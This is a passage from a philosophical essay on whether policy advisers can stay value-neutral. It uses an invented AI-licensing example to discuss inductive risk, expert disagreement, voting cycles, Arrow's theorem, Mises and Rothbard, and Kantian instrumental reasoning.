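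The researchers could publish all three figures, as Schurz's demand for openness about uncertainty suggests. But a large study may involve hundreds of such choices, and scientists make some of them without noticing. Schurz accepts this and regards neutrality as a standard to aim for. He asks scientists to make these risks as explicit as they can and to admit when they cannot estimate them. This rule is sensible for scientists, but it means that a user will rarely know the overall risk.

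Douglas also argues on moral grounds that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for harm they could have foreseen, because people act on what scientists tell them. Schurz reports that Douglas and her co-author Branch now argue that science should give up the value-free ideal, at a time when leading scientific associations expect scientists to share responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their work. If our researcher knows that legislators will ignore her caveats and treat "eight accidents" as a promise, those caveats do not free her of responsibility for the result.

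Schurz calls their conclusion a non sequitur, because scientists can meet this responsibility by explaining what follows from the users' own values. He seems right that being responsible for consequences does not require the researcher to choose the legislature's trade-offs. But the researcher may not always be free to explain this. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that advisers must make value judgements for pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. If the legislature's questionnaire allows only "low", "medium" or "high", the researcher has to round her probability to one of them, and then has reason to ask which rounding error would do more harm.

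Most specialists agree with the critics. In *For Values in Science*, Brown describes a near consensus that science must be value-laden "in some respect". But this claim is weak, because someone could accept it and still hold that a particular forecast is neutral enough for a legislature to use.

*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that Douglas's approach lets a scientist who favours an action interpret the evidence so that it supports the action. Douglas guards against this by allowing values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but never to count as evidence themselves. The distinction is clear in theory, but a legislator who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the researcher accepted weaker evidence because a mistake would be serious or because she wanted licensing.

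### When experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred

Suppose the researcher turns from ordinary accidents to a single AI catastrophe that might happen in the coming decade. It would cost the country 600 billion dollars. Licensing would again cost 6 billion and would prevent the catastrophe completely. These figures are also invented. The threshold C/L is 6/600, so licensing is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is above 1 per cent. If licensing had a 50 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold would be 2 per cent.

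She asks a group of experts for the probability, and their answers run from 0.1 to 10 per cent. A spread this wide would not be surprising, because seismologists can compare new tremors with records of earlier ones, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Licensing costs 6 billion, and the expected loss it averts is 0.6 billion if the lowest estimate is right and 60 billion if the highest is.

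The researcher can report all this and remain neutral, as long as she says whom she asked. It is a fact that these experts gave these estimates, and the threshold follows from the costs. Schurz mentions the philosopher Gregor Betz as another defender of making the risk of error explicit. The researcher can do this even if she distrusts the experts' figures, by saying that nobody has been able to rule out a probability of 10 per cent. If she distrusts even that, she can say that nobody knows. Admitting ignorance carries very little inductive risk, so Rudner's regress is hardly a worry here. But the legislators still have to vote, and her statements help them less as they become more cautious.

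To tell the legislators which way to vote, she needs either a single figure or a rule for deciding without one. There are several to choose from:

| Method | Result | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest estimate | 0.1 per cent | No new rule |
| Average the lowest and highest estimates | 5.05 per cent | Licensing |
| Take the square root of their product | 1 per cent | Tie |
| Make the worst outcome as good as possible | Lose 6 billion at most, not 600 billion | Licensing |
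| Make the best outcome as good as possible | Lose nothing, not 6 billion | No new rule |

The third method, the geometric mean, treats 0.1 and 10 as equally far from 1, because each differs from it by a factor of ten. Here, the choice between this and an ordinary average determines whether the result is a tie or a clear case for licensing.

The fourth method is the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases where the prior probabilities are unknown. Jeffrey called it a counsel of extreme pessimism, since anyone who follows it acts as if nature were trying to harm them. He granted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but thought we lack an account of when. What the rule recommends also depends on which outcome a person considers worst. Some citizens may fear that a future government would use the licensing agency to silence its opponents, and think this worse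 than losing 600 billion dollars. For them, the rule favours having no agency.

Germany's Radiation Protection Commission, an advisory body, faced a similar difficulty in 2001, during a debate about the long-term effects of mobile phones. As Carrier recounts, the commission examined whether known causal processes or epidemiological results pointed to any harm. It refused to invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for protection against a likely and significant risk before science has established the effect, to recommend lower radiation limits. The commission considered setting a limit on that basis a political decision about how much protection is desirable.

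Carrier thinks this refusal made the commission's work politically fruitless. Like Schurz, he would rather have advisers offer politicians alternatives suited to different goals. Our researcher could recommend licensing to a legislature that wants to avoid the worst financial loss, and no new rule to a legislature that will pay for protection only if even the lowest estimate justifies it. But it would be hard to build a public campaign on these two conditional recommendations.

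### Value judgements and judgements of fact

A researcher can settle on a figure without making a value judgement. In the *Economic Journal* in 1972, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng distinguished value judgements from subjective judgements of fact. "The probability of catastrophe is about 3 per cent" is a judgement of fact, even if the evidence does not settle it and two careful experts could disagree. If the researcher believes this and recommends licensing to a legislature that decides by expected costs, she adds no value judgement of her own. She should still tell the legislators that the figure is her own judgement, because they may trust someone else's more.

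If an adviser believes the probability of a danger is 0.5 per cent but reports 3 per cent because she thinks underestimating it would be worse than exaggerating it, she has hidden a value judgement inside a statement of fact. Readers would see the same figure if she really believed the probability was 3 per cent.

The threshold helps show whether two people disagree about facts or values. Suppose a supporter of licensing puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent and an opponent puts it at 0.1 per cent, while both accept that licensing would cost 6 billion dollars and a catastrophe 600 billion. Each would change position if they adopted the other's estimate, so their dispute is about the facts. Now suppose that both put the probability at 0.5 per cent, but the supporter thinks the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 2,000 billion dollars. Her threshold is then 0.3 per cent, while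 the opponent's is still 1 per cent. They differ only in their values, so a better forecast might not lead them to agree.

Disputes over rules against AI catastrophes probably come from disagreements about facts more often than the participants' moral language suggests. People who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible can still disagree greatly about how likely it is. But their values can differ greatly too. If the catastrophe could end human life, one person may count only the people alive at the time, while another also counts everyone who would have been born later. The second person's L could be thousands of times as large as the first's. Many disputes over AI rules also don't involve catastrophe. Two legislators may agree on how many qualified applicants an automated hiring system would wrongly reject, but disagree about whether the savings justify those rejections.

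Exchanging estimates is a good test only if people form them independently of the policies they favour. Someone who hates the idea of a licensing agency may find it easy to believe that the risk is small. If new evidence raises his estimate above 1 per cent, he may start to question the 600 billion figure instead.

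## Whose ends count and how an analyst can know them

Step 2 of the five-step argument is the claim that the people addressed hold the end E. The legislature made this claim easy for the researcher to check by telling her what it wanted. Nobody has told her what newspaper readers want, so she has to infer it from what they say, how they vote or how they answer pollsters. She may also find that they want different things.

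### Mises on measures that defeat their own purpose

Ludwig von Mises insisted that economics contains no value judgements, but he was also one of the most uncompromising advocates of laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets almost entirely free of government intervention. These positions are hard to combine, so he relied on step 2 more than most economists.

Mises (1949) explained in *Human Action* how a neutral economist can call a measure bad. Suppose people recommend a measure because they expect it to bring about p, but an economist finds that it brings about g instead, which even its supporters consider undesirable. If she then calls the measure bad, she means only that it is unsuitable from the point of view of people who want p. Mises thought that economists who attacked tariffs had argued this way, and that an economist who calls minimum wages a bad policy means nothing more.

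He made the same argument about price controls. Suppose a government caps the price of milk so that poor families can buy more. At the lower price people want more milk, but some farmers now lose money on it and produce less, so the shops run out. Families end up with less milk than before, which defeats the government's purpose.

This argument requires much less than step 1. The economist doesn't have to compare the cap with every other way of getting milk to poor families, or weigh milk against anything else, as long as the cap achieves nothing else its supporters want. But she has shown only that the cap fails. To argue for laissez-faire as a whole, Mises also needed an end that nearly everyone shares.

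Mises thought prosperity was such an end. In *Praxeology and Liberalism*, a passage from the same book, he claims that the immense majority prefer health and abundance to misery and starvation. As proof, he says that socialist, nationalist and Christian parties all promise their followers plenty, and that none has ever told people its programme would make them poorer. If he is right, these parties disagree about means, which economists can study. He admitted that liberalism, in the nineteenth-century sense of a doctrine of free markets and limited government, is not neutral about ends. Its teachings, he accepted, are valid only for people who share its values, but he thought almost everybody did.

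### Rothbard's objections

Murray Rothbard was also an Austrian-school economist who favoured free markets, but he rejected this defence of them. In an essay in Dolan's *The Foundations of Modern Austrian Economics* (1976), he asks how Mises could know that supporters of price controls don't want shortages. Some may be socialists who see controls as a step towards full collectivism. Egalitarians may prefer a shortage because it stops the rich from using their money to buy more than the poor. People who think society is too affluent may welcome lower consumption, and others may want jobs in the office that enforces the controls. Rothbard argues that if even one supporter understands the effects and still wants the measure, an economist who calls it bad has taken a side.

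He also objects that people care about when things happen. A shopper may accept that cheap milk now will mean empty shelves later, and want the cheap milk anyway. Mises said that the free market harmonises people's "rightly understood" interests, meaning their long-run interests. But as a value-free scientist, he could not tell the shopper or anyone else that their preference for the present was too strong.

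Finally, a majority may want prosperity and still give up some of it for equality. Mises expected such majorities to change their minds. He thought egalitarian policies in Europe had nearly used up the wealth of the rich, so the masses would soon have to pay for further measures themselves. Rothbard replies that they might be willing to pay, and that Mises's argument gives no reason to repeal existing measures.

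The objection about equality is the strongest. Parties' promises are good evidence that people want prosperity, but not that they want it more than equality or security. Most arguments over policy are about how much of one to give up for another. Mises was in the same position as an analyst who knows that a legislature wants few accidents and low prices, but not how large a price increase it would accept to prevent an accident.

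Rothbard's doubts about knowing people's motives are less serious for our researcher. Rothbard relies on Mises's own doctrine that only people's actions reveal what they value, and concludes that an economist can't know scientifically why anyone supports a policy. But he allows that historians and psychologists can make informed estimates of motives, and step 2 requires only such estimates. In *Power and Market* he grants that support for price controls would probably fall considerably if people generally knew their effects, and denies only that economic theory could establish this.

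### The Swiss vote for farmers

Rothbard took some of his evidence from William Rappard, a friend of Mises who had long wondered how Mises could be neutral about values while arguing so fiercely about policy. After reading *Human Action*, Rappard (1956) concluded in *On Freedom and Free Enterprise* that Mises was consistent, because he assumed that nearly all parties pursue the same economic ends. Rappard doubted this assumption and asked whether British voters supported very high taxes on large incomes because they expected to gain money or because they disliked inequality.

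Rappard's best example was Switzerland, his own country. Farmers made up less than a fifth of the population, yet voters had repeatedly protected them from foreign competition in corn, dairy products and wine, often in referendums after long and outspoken campaigns. According to Rappard, the urban majority wanted a more agricultural Switzerland even if it was poorer, and did not believe that protecting farmers would raise its own income.

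A vote like this is better evidence than a party's promise, because the voters accepted a cost. But it doesn't show why they accepted it, since people with different aims can vote the same way. Rappard vouches for his compatriots' motives from personal knowledge. If some voters wanted home-grown food in case of war, as in Robbins's example of the wheat tariff, an economist could tell them that storing grain might serve them better. She could tell voters who wanted farms for their own sake only what the farms cost.

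### Reading ends off arguments

J. Patrick Gunning, an economist at Feng Chia University in Taiwan, thinks that Rothbard misread Mises. In *How to Be a Value-free Advocate of Laissez Faire*, he points out that Mises never claimed to know what every supporter of a measure wants. Mises spoke of the purpose of those who recommend it, which he took from their own arguments. If someone recommends price controls as a way to make milk plentiful, an economist can test whether they would do so. If someone else wants full collectivism, Mises could agree that price controls might help bring it about.

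Gunning treats prosperity in the same way. Mises assumed that people want it but did not claim to know that they do. He was criticizing socialism and interventionism (the view that governments should steer a market economy by controls). Defenders of both also promised material progress, so he could judge their policies by a standard they had accepted.

Gunning gives analysts a sensible rule for answering an argument. Suppose the association of AI developers says that licensing would delay medical uses of AI and so lead to deaths. An analyst can investigate whether it would without knowing whether the developers care about patients or profits, because their motive doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

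The rule works less well for finding out what people want. Lobbyists choose arguments that will persuade others, so an association that worries about profits may talk about patients. If the researcher shows that licensing would not delay medical research, she has refuted the association's argument, but she can't conclude that licensing serves the association's ends. Gunning's reading also narrows what Mises proved, because it lets Mises answer socialists who promise abundance but not Rappard's Swiss voters, who had knowingly chosen something other than abundance.

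### Asking people directly

Answers to opinion polls, which seem to offer a way round this difficulty, depend on how general the question is. In 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed American adults about AI. Nearly everyone agreed that there should be rules for AI safety and security, but only slightly more than half said that the US government should write rules for companies. Asked to choose, about four in five wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly, while about one in ten preferred the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules.

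A campaigner for licensing could accurately quote the first result, and an opponent the second. Almost everyone shares the general end of safety, but they disagree about who should pursue it. The question about speed is more useful because it mentions a sacrifice, but it doesn't specify how much slower development would be, and it leaves out prices. Someone who would wait an extra year for a better chatbot may not want to pay a fifth more for it.

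The researcher could ask about licensing itself, with a question such as "Should a company need a permit before it releases a powerful AI system?" or "Should officials be able to block new AI services if this raised prices by a fifth?" Both describe her proposal, but she should expect fewer people to say yes to the second. Neither wording is neutral, because each leaves out something the other includes. She could ask half the sample each question and publish both results, but she couldn't then write that the poll shows what the public wants.

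### When majorities go round in a circle

Even a researcher who knows exactly what every voter wants may be unable to say what the public wants. Her forecasts are that licensing would avert eight accidents at a cost of 6 billion dollars, and liability five at a cost of 2 billion. Suppose the voters fall into three groups, all of which accept these forecasts. Group A would have the country pay up to 2 billion to avert an accident, group B 0.5 billion and group C 0.7 billion. Group C also hates litigation, and values avoiding the lawsuits liability would bring at 3 billion. The table shows what each regime is worth to each group, in billions.

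| Group | Share of voters | Licensing | Liability | No new rule | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 8 | 0 | Licensing, liability, no new rule |
| B | 35% | −2 | 0.5 | 0 | Liability, no new rule, licensing |
| C | 25% | −0.4 | −1.5 | 0 | No new rule, licensing, liability |

Group C's ranking would be impossible if its members cared only about accidents and costs. Anyone who cared only about those and preferred no new rule to liability would value averting an accident at less than 0.4 billion, and would rank licensing last.

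When the voters compare the regimes two at a time, groups A and C prefer licensing to liability, so licensing wins 65 to 35. Groups A and B prefer liability to no new rule, so liability wins 75 to 25. But groups B and C prefer no new rule to licensing, so no new rule wins 60 to 40. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle in which each regime loses to another, even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

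To name a winner, the researcher has to choose a voting rule:

| Voting rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Licensing, with 40 per cent |
| Two points for a first choice and one for a second | Liability, with 110 points to 105 for licensing and 85 for no new rule |
| Licensing against liability, then the winner against no new rule | No new rule |

The last procedure resembles how many parliaments settle the content of a bill and then vote on whether to pass it. If the legislature's rules prescribe this procedure, the researcher can report the result as the legislature's decision. Newspaper readers have no prescribed procedure, so if she counts first choices and tells them that "the public wants licensing", a colleague could count the same data differently and say that the public wants liability.

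She might try to avoid the problem by counting how strongly people feel. Averaged across all voters, licensing is worth 3.2 billion and liability 3.0 billion, so licensing wins. But if group A's members put 1.8 billion on an averted accident instead of 2 billion, liability wins by 2.60 to 2.56. Group A's members would then have a reason to exaggerate how much they value averting an accident. Averaging also assumes that a sum of money means the same to everyone, which a poor voter might dispute.

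### What Arrow's theorem adds

One might hope that a cleverer rule would turn people's rankings into a single public ranking without these difficulties. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that rules this out under fairly mild conditions. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. We want a rule that produces a complete and consistent public ranking, and we want it to satisfy four conditions:

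- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the public ranking puts X above Y.
- Whether the public ranking puts X above Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the public ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails in our example because it doesn't produce a consistent ranking. The points system produces one, but violates the third condition. It ranks liability above licensing when all three regimes are on the list. If the legislature removes the "no new rule" option, licensing beats liability by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

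The theorem doesn't rule out a public preference. If the members of group C stopped minding litigation, they would rank liability first, no new rule second and licensing third. Liability would then beat licensing by 60 to 40 and would beat no new rule unanimously. Most voting rules would select it, and the researcher could reasonably say that the public prefers it. Because that conclusion depends on voters' preferences, she needs to find out how people rank all the options, which a poll about support for licensing doesn't measure.

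### Unanimity and the status quo

The American economist James Buchanan favoured a stricter test, the unanimity principle. As Rothbard describes it, an economist can safely advocate a policy if everyone in society also advocates it. No majority then imposes its ends on a minority, and no voting rule is needed to compare their ends.

No regime in our example passes this test, so the country would adopt no new rule, although three-quarters of the voters prefer liability. If licensing had long been the law, the same principle would prevent its repeal, although 60 per cent would rather have no new rule. The outcome depends on which regime came first. Rothbard concludes that an economist who adopts the principle makes a massive value judgement in favour of the status quo.

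His historical example is the early nineteenth-century debate in the British Parliament on abolishing slavery. Some people held that the winners from a reform should compensate anyone it makes worse off, so they wanted compensation for the slaves' owners. Benjamin Pearson, a supporter of free trade, answered that he had thought it was the slaves who should have been compensated. Anyone who asks only whether a change leaves somebody worse off accepts what people owned before it.

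Compensation also gives people a reason to lie. If a railway's smoke damages land that would sell for $100,000, the farmer who owns it may say his attachment to it is worth $10 million. Rothbard says no outside observer can check this. A developer who could block licensing until the government paid him enough would have the same reason to overstate his losses.

Unanimous support for a change would still be excellent evidence for step 2. Buchanan's principle causes trouble when the economist treats people's disagreement as a reason to leave things as they are.

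### Pareto improvements and the Hennipman–Blaug dispute

Economists often use a related test based on people's preferences rather than their votes. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A situation is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. In our example, all three regimes are Pareto optimal relative to one another because any move between them would displease somebody, so the test can't help the researcher choose. Organizations and Markets' *The Pareto Criterion and Ethics* (2006) points out that even a society with slavery can count as Pareto optimal.

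In the early 1990s, Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, and Pieter Hennipman argued about whether an economist can, without making a value judgement, recommend a change that helps some people and hurts nobody. Hands (2013), in *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics*, reconstructs the dispute. Blaug found three value judgements in the idea of Pareto optimality: that each person is the best judge of their own welfare, that social welfare consists only of the welfare of individuals, and that we may not compare one person's welfare with another's. Hands objects that the third is a claim about what economists can measure, not an ethical claim.

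Hennipman replied that economists can treat efficiency as a given goal without endorsing it. They can then identify efficient arrangements, and recommend them only on condition that someone accepts that goal. In his example, an economist might be able to tell an efficient Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, from an inefficient one, and strongly prefer the inefficient one.

The exchange became heated and settled little. Hennipman titled his last reply *Moving in circles*. Hands thinks the two men often talked past each other, partly because Blaug counted judgements about how to do science well as normative, while Hennipman used the word only for ethical judgements.

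Each of them was right about part of this question. "This change would leave some people better off by their own standards and nobody worse off" is a statement of fact, as Hennipman thought. "So the government should make the change" needs the further premise that people should get what they want. As Organizations and Markets points out, the Pareto criterion is neutral about which preferences people have, but someone could consistently think it bad that certain people get what they want. Mises Wire's *Mises's Vision for Value-Free Economics* similarly complains that Mises himself did not clearly separate economics from preference utilitarianism, the ethical theory that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.

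### Working from the public's values

Some philosophers of science accept that researchers need values, and ask whose they should use. In *Democratic Values*, S. Andrew Schroeder considers what could justify public trust in science that depends on values. He holds that scientists who must appeal to values in their research should appeal to democratic ones. Kristen Intemann has defended a similar view. Schroeder rejects the proposals that scientists need only be open about the values they chose and that a scientist's values must match those of each member of the public.

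This would tell our researcher where to look for the worth of an averted accident, but she has to be careful about what she asks. The average figure among the three groups is 1.15 billion dollars, and the middle voter's is 0.7 billion. On her forecasts, liability is the best regime at either value. Yet 65 per cent of these voters prefer licensing to liability, because group C hates litigation. She missed this because she asked only about accidents. If she also asks about litigation, she runs into the cycle again.

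In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed that economists rank the possible states of society by a "social welfare function" based on the values that prevail in the community. Paul Samuelson defended this as legitimate analysis. As Hands recounts, Samuelson compared it to studying how Robinson Crusoe should run his island to satisfy his curious tastes, which an economist can do without sharing them. But Crusoe is one person with one set of preferences. Arrow's theorem shows that a community's social welfare function can't be derived from individual rankings alone if it must meet Arrow's four conditions. Samuelson accepted that someone has to compare one person's gains with another's losses, and that this is an ethical matter.

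Rothbard objected more bluntly to borrowing the community's values. He wrote that an economist who calls for equality because the people want it has abandoned neutrality just as much as one who calls for it because he wants it himself. This objection is weak against an economist who only reports that people want equality and that a certain tax would bring it about. It is stronger against one who also tells the government to introduce the tax, since he seems to rely on the view that the people ought to get what they want.

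That view becomes uncomfortable when the public's values are bad. Suppose most voters would give no weight to AI accidents that harm only foreigners, and licensing is worthwhile only if those accidents count. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder asks whether a scientist who invites the public's values must accept values she finds morally unacceptable or may veto them. His subtitle, "When Scientists Should Ignore the Public", suggests she sometimes may. If our researcher counts the foreigners anyway, she is relying on her own value. If she leaves them out and recommends no new rule, she can say she is following the public, but a critic can still ask why the public should decide whether foreigners count.

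## From what people want to what they ought to do

Suppose the researcher overcomes all these difficulties. The legislators vote unanimously to avert at least six serious accidents over the coming decade, and they mean it. She forecasts that licensing would avert eight and liability five, so licensing is the only regime on her list that would reach the target. Steps 1 and 2 of the five-step argument are now both true. Step 3 concludes that the legislature ought to adopt licensing, but neither of the first two steps contains an "ought", so by Hume's principle they cannot establish that conclusion on their own.

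### Kant's principle

The usual explanation of why people ought to take the means to their ends goes back to Immanuel Kant. He wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that "whoever wills the end, wills also (so far as reason decides his conduct)" the indispensable means within his power. His example is bisecting a line exactly, which mathematicians teach requires drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. Someone who knows this and fully wills to bisect the line also wills to draw the arcs, because willing something as one's own effect already means thinking of oneself as acting to produce it. Kant called an instruction like "draw the arcs if you want to bisect the line" a hypothetical imperative. A categorical imperative, such as the duty not to make false promises, binds people whatever they want.

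The principle applies only to indispensable means, so a legislature that merely wanted fewer accidents could reject licensing and choose liability instead.

The end also has to be definite. Kant thought nobody could be sure what would make them happy, because wealth might bring envy and a long life might be a long misery. He concluded that rules for becoming happy are advice, not commands. "Safe and beneficial AI" seems about as indefinite as happiness, whereas "at least six accidents averted" is a target a regime either meets or misses.

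### Narrow and wide scope

The sentence "If you have an end, you ought to take the necessary means" can be read in two ways, depending on how much of it the "ought" governs. Let W stand for "the legislature has E as an end", M for "the legislature takes the means" and O for "it ought to be the case that".

- Narrow scope: W → OM. If the legislature has the end, it ought to take the means.
- Wide scope: O(W → M), or equivalently O(¬W ∨ M). The legislature ought either to give up the end or to take the means.

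On the narrow reading, W and W → OM together imply OM, so the legislature ought to adopt licensing. On the wide reading, W and O(W → M) do not imply OM, because the best thing the legislature could do might be to give up the end and not adopt licensing. In that case, it ought either to give up the end or to adopt licensing, and it does have the end, but it is false that it ought to adopt licensing. Similarly, a park may require people either to leave their dogs at home or to put them on a lead. If a woman's dog is running loose, it doesn't follow that she ought to put it on a lead, because she could take it home.

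We could derive OM from the wide reading by adding OW, the premise that the legislature *ought* to have the end. But the researcher hoped to do without that kind of premise.

### A poisoner and a murderous majority

Only the narrow reading, then, supports step 3, but it also implies that people ought to take the means to their ends even when doing so would be wicked or crazy. As Way remarks in *Instrumental Rationality*, people ought not to take such means. Michael Bratman and John Broome have pressed a related objection, known as the bootstrapping objection, that people cannot create a reason to do something merely by adopting an end that requires it.

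Suppose a man has decided to kill his uncle with poison, and knows that three spoonfuls are necessary because one would only make the uncle ill. On the narrow reading, he ought to put three spoonfuls in the soup, when in fact he ought to put in none. If he absent-mindedly uses one, he has reasoned badly, but the outcome is better than if he had reasoned well. Kant compared a doctor's instructions for curing a patient with a poisoner's for killing one, and said that they are of equal value in so far as each achieves its purpose. That is true of the instructions, but their effectiveness doesn't give the poisoner any reason to follow them.

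Rothbard gives a political version in his essay in Dolan's collection. He imagines a society in which the great majority hate redheads and want to murder them all. Because there are so few redheads, killing them would hardly reduce production, and nobody can tell the majority that the policy will make them poor. Rothbard aimed this example at Mises. He thought Mises could not object to the murders either as an economist or as a liberal who wanted majorities to reach their goals.

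The example counts equally against step 3. An analyst could compare ways of finding the redheads and correctly show that only a compulsory register of hair colour would find them all. Step 1 is true, and step 2 is true of the majority. If step 3 followed, the majority ought to set up the register. Confirming the end by a referendum or a survey of the public's values would not help, because the majority's wish to kill redheads was never in doubt.

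The narrow reading also fails for ends that harm nobody. A man who intends to count every blade of grass on his lawn will have to get down on his knees, but it is hard to believe that he therefore ought to. We are less likely to notice the mistake when the end is harmless, and we may not notice it at all when the end is as attractive as fewer accidents, because we already think the end is worth pursuing and supply that missing premise ourselves.

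Rippon points out, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, that if we restricted the principle to ends that people should have, we could no longer explain what is rational about reasoning well towards a bad end. A poisoner who measures his dose, for example, reasons more competently than one who forgets to.

In *The Hypothetical Imperative?* (2005), Mark Schroeder (not the S. Andrew Schroeder who wrote about democratic values) argues that Kant held the narrow reading and had an answer to the bootstrapping objection. Kant used "will" both for bare choice, which animals also have, and for the faculty by which people give themselves laws. On this interpretation, people can choose to murder redheads but cannot will it in the second sense, because the Categorical Imperative limits what anyone can will in that sense. A murderous end therefore never satisfies the condition "if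 you will the end". In *Were Kant's Hypothetical Imperatives Wide-Scope Oughts?* (2014), Rippon replies that this cannot fully answer the objection.

Even if it did, it would not help our researcher. In step 2 she would have to show that the legislature wills its target in Kant's demanding sense. No resolution or opinion poll could show that, because willing in this sense depends partly on whether the target is morally permissible.

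### What the wide reading allows

On the wide reading, the poisoner ought either to use three spoonfuls or to give up his plan. He can do as he ought by giving it up, and so can the majority. This explains why a would-be murderer who refuses the necessary means seems muddled, without implying that he should go ahead. The researcher can still tell the legislators that they cannot consistently keep their target, believe her forecasts and reject licensing. This is the kind of consistency test Weber allowed scientists to apply, but it does not let her tell them which of the three to change.

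One of the three ways the legislators could become consistent is to stop believing her forecasts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* notes, that seems less rational than giving up the end or taking the means, yet the wide-scope requirement treats all three alike.

Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, compares requirements that depend on a person's ends with traffic law. If a state forbids right turns at a red light, a driver can avoid breaking the law by waiting, and so complying with it, or by leaving the state, and so no longer being subject to it. Schroeder thinks people who give up an end are likewise no longer subject to a requirement that binds only those who have the end. He also finds it hard to see what could impose a requirement on every rational agent, whatever their ends, just as New York's legislature could hardly regulate drivers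 in Cairo.

Schroeder may be right, but he is writing about requirements of rationality. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero's *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) distinguishes what would make a person's attitudes fit together from what that person has reason to do. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and intends to press the button because he knows it will start one, has attitudes that fit together very well. If Schroeder is right, legislators who keep the target and believe the forecasts are irrational to refuse licensing, but that doesn't settle whether they ought to adopt it.

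The wide reading has a harder problem with people who cannot give up their end. If the dog owner is too far from home to take the dog back, the lead is her only way of doing what the park requires. Similarly, officials cannot repeal the statute that gives their agency its purpose. If they ought to take the means or drop the end, and they cannot drop it, it seems to follow that they ought to take the means. That conclusion may be harmless for a food safety agency, but the same reasoning would imply that officials at an agency for finding redheads ought to take the means to find them.

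Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent because we have reason to govern ourselves. On his view, someone who cannot revise an end is not governing himself in that matter, so he lacks this reason there. Brunero objects that a person may not know that she cannot revise her end, and may deliberate carefully and decide on the means. She does seem to be governing herself, so she would still have the reason. Officials can usually give up the ends of their office by resigning, so this disputed case rarely applies to them.

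### Wanted and valuable

Schurz's schema for necessary means has the conclusion OE → OM, so it supplies the missing "ought" only if we already have OE, the statement that E is valuable or obligatory. Schurz insists that OE cannot be reduced to a fact about what some or many people value. But he words the condition as someone *accepting* E as a fundamental value, and a hasty reader could take the legislature's vote as proof that this condition holds. In the more exact symbolic version, W and OE → OM together imply nothing about M, so the vote cannot stand in for OE.

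Even people who assert OE cannot always infer that someone ought to take the means to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. He must accept the invitation to review it, but if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Many people think he ought to decline. Similarly, suppose the legislature ought to create a licensing agency and pay for inspectors, but everyone knows it will never fund them. An agency without inspectors would waste applicants' time and give the public false confidence, so perhaps the legislature ought not to create it.

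Anyone who says this has to accept that the legislature cannot do everything it ought to do, since it ought to create and fund the agency and also ought not to create it. Benjamin Kiesewetter regards this as a serious problem. It would be safer for the researcher to forecast what legislators will do with the law after they pass it, and to treat that conduct as one of the facts.

### If wanting something is enough

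The objections so far depend on the assumption that wanting an end doesn't give a person any reason to pursue it. Several philosophers think that it does, or that there would be no reasons at all without a motive of this kind.

Bernard Williams argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that someone who has a reason to do something must be able to act on it, and that nobody acts without a motive. He concluded that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He counted desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation among these motives. On his account, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol, even if he believes it is gin.

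In a later essay Williams described a man who treats his wife badly and cares about nothing that would move him to stop. We can call him selfish or brutal, but Williams denied that he has a reason to treat her better. This view is hard to accept, but those who reject it must explain what the claim that he has a reason would mean to him when it could never move him.

Williams would accept much of the researcher's argument. Her forecasts can correct mistaken beliefs about licensing, as a label would correct a mistake about the bottle of petrol. If the legislators would come to support licensing by thinking clearly about what it does, they have a reason to support it, and she can say so without caring about accidents herself. But the cost of 6 billion dollars, or a dislike of official discretion, may give them stronger reasons to vote against it. And a developer who cares about nothing that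 licensing would achieve has no reason to want it, although the law would still bind him.

Mark Schroeder develops a different version in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). In his example, Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it. If there will be dancing at a party, that is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder explains the difference by their desires, and argues that all reasons depend on desires in a similar way. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote what that person desires.

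It follows that the poisoner has a reason to use three spoonfuls. Schroeder accepts such results but thinks they sound worse than they are, because people usually say "there is no reason" when a reason is too weak to be worth mentioning. For example, saying that you have a reason to eat your car sounds mad, but a little less so once someone adds that the car contains iron. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a college that can change its policy only if everyone agrees, where one old don vetoes every reform. A defender of Schroeder could say that the reformers have some reason to kill him but overwhelming reasons not to.

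Schroeder also denies that stronger desires always give weightier reasons. The majority may loathe redheads intensely and still have only a weak reason to kill them. He thinks practically any desire would support moral reasons, so the majority also has weighty reasons to leave the redheads alone.

This makes the view much easier to believe, but less useful to the researcher. On a cruder theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires, so the value the legislators themselves put on averting an accident could help settle what they ought to do. But that theory also implies that the madman ought to press the button. On Schroeder's view, the legislators' figure shows how much they want fewer accidents but not how much weight that desire deserves. The researcher may conclude that the legislators have some reason to adopt licensing. To conclude that they ought to adopt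 it, she must also judge how much the competing reasons weigh, which she can't learn from her forecasts.

### Kolodny's doubts

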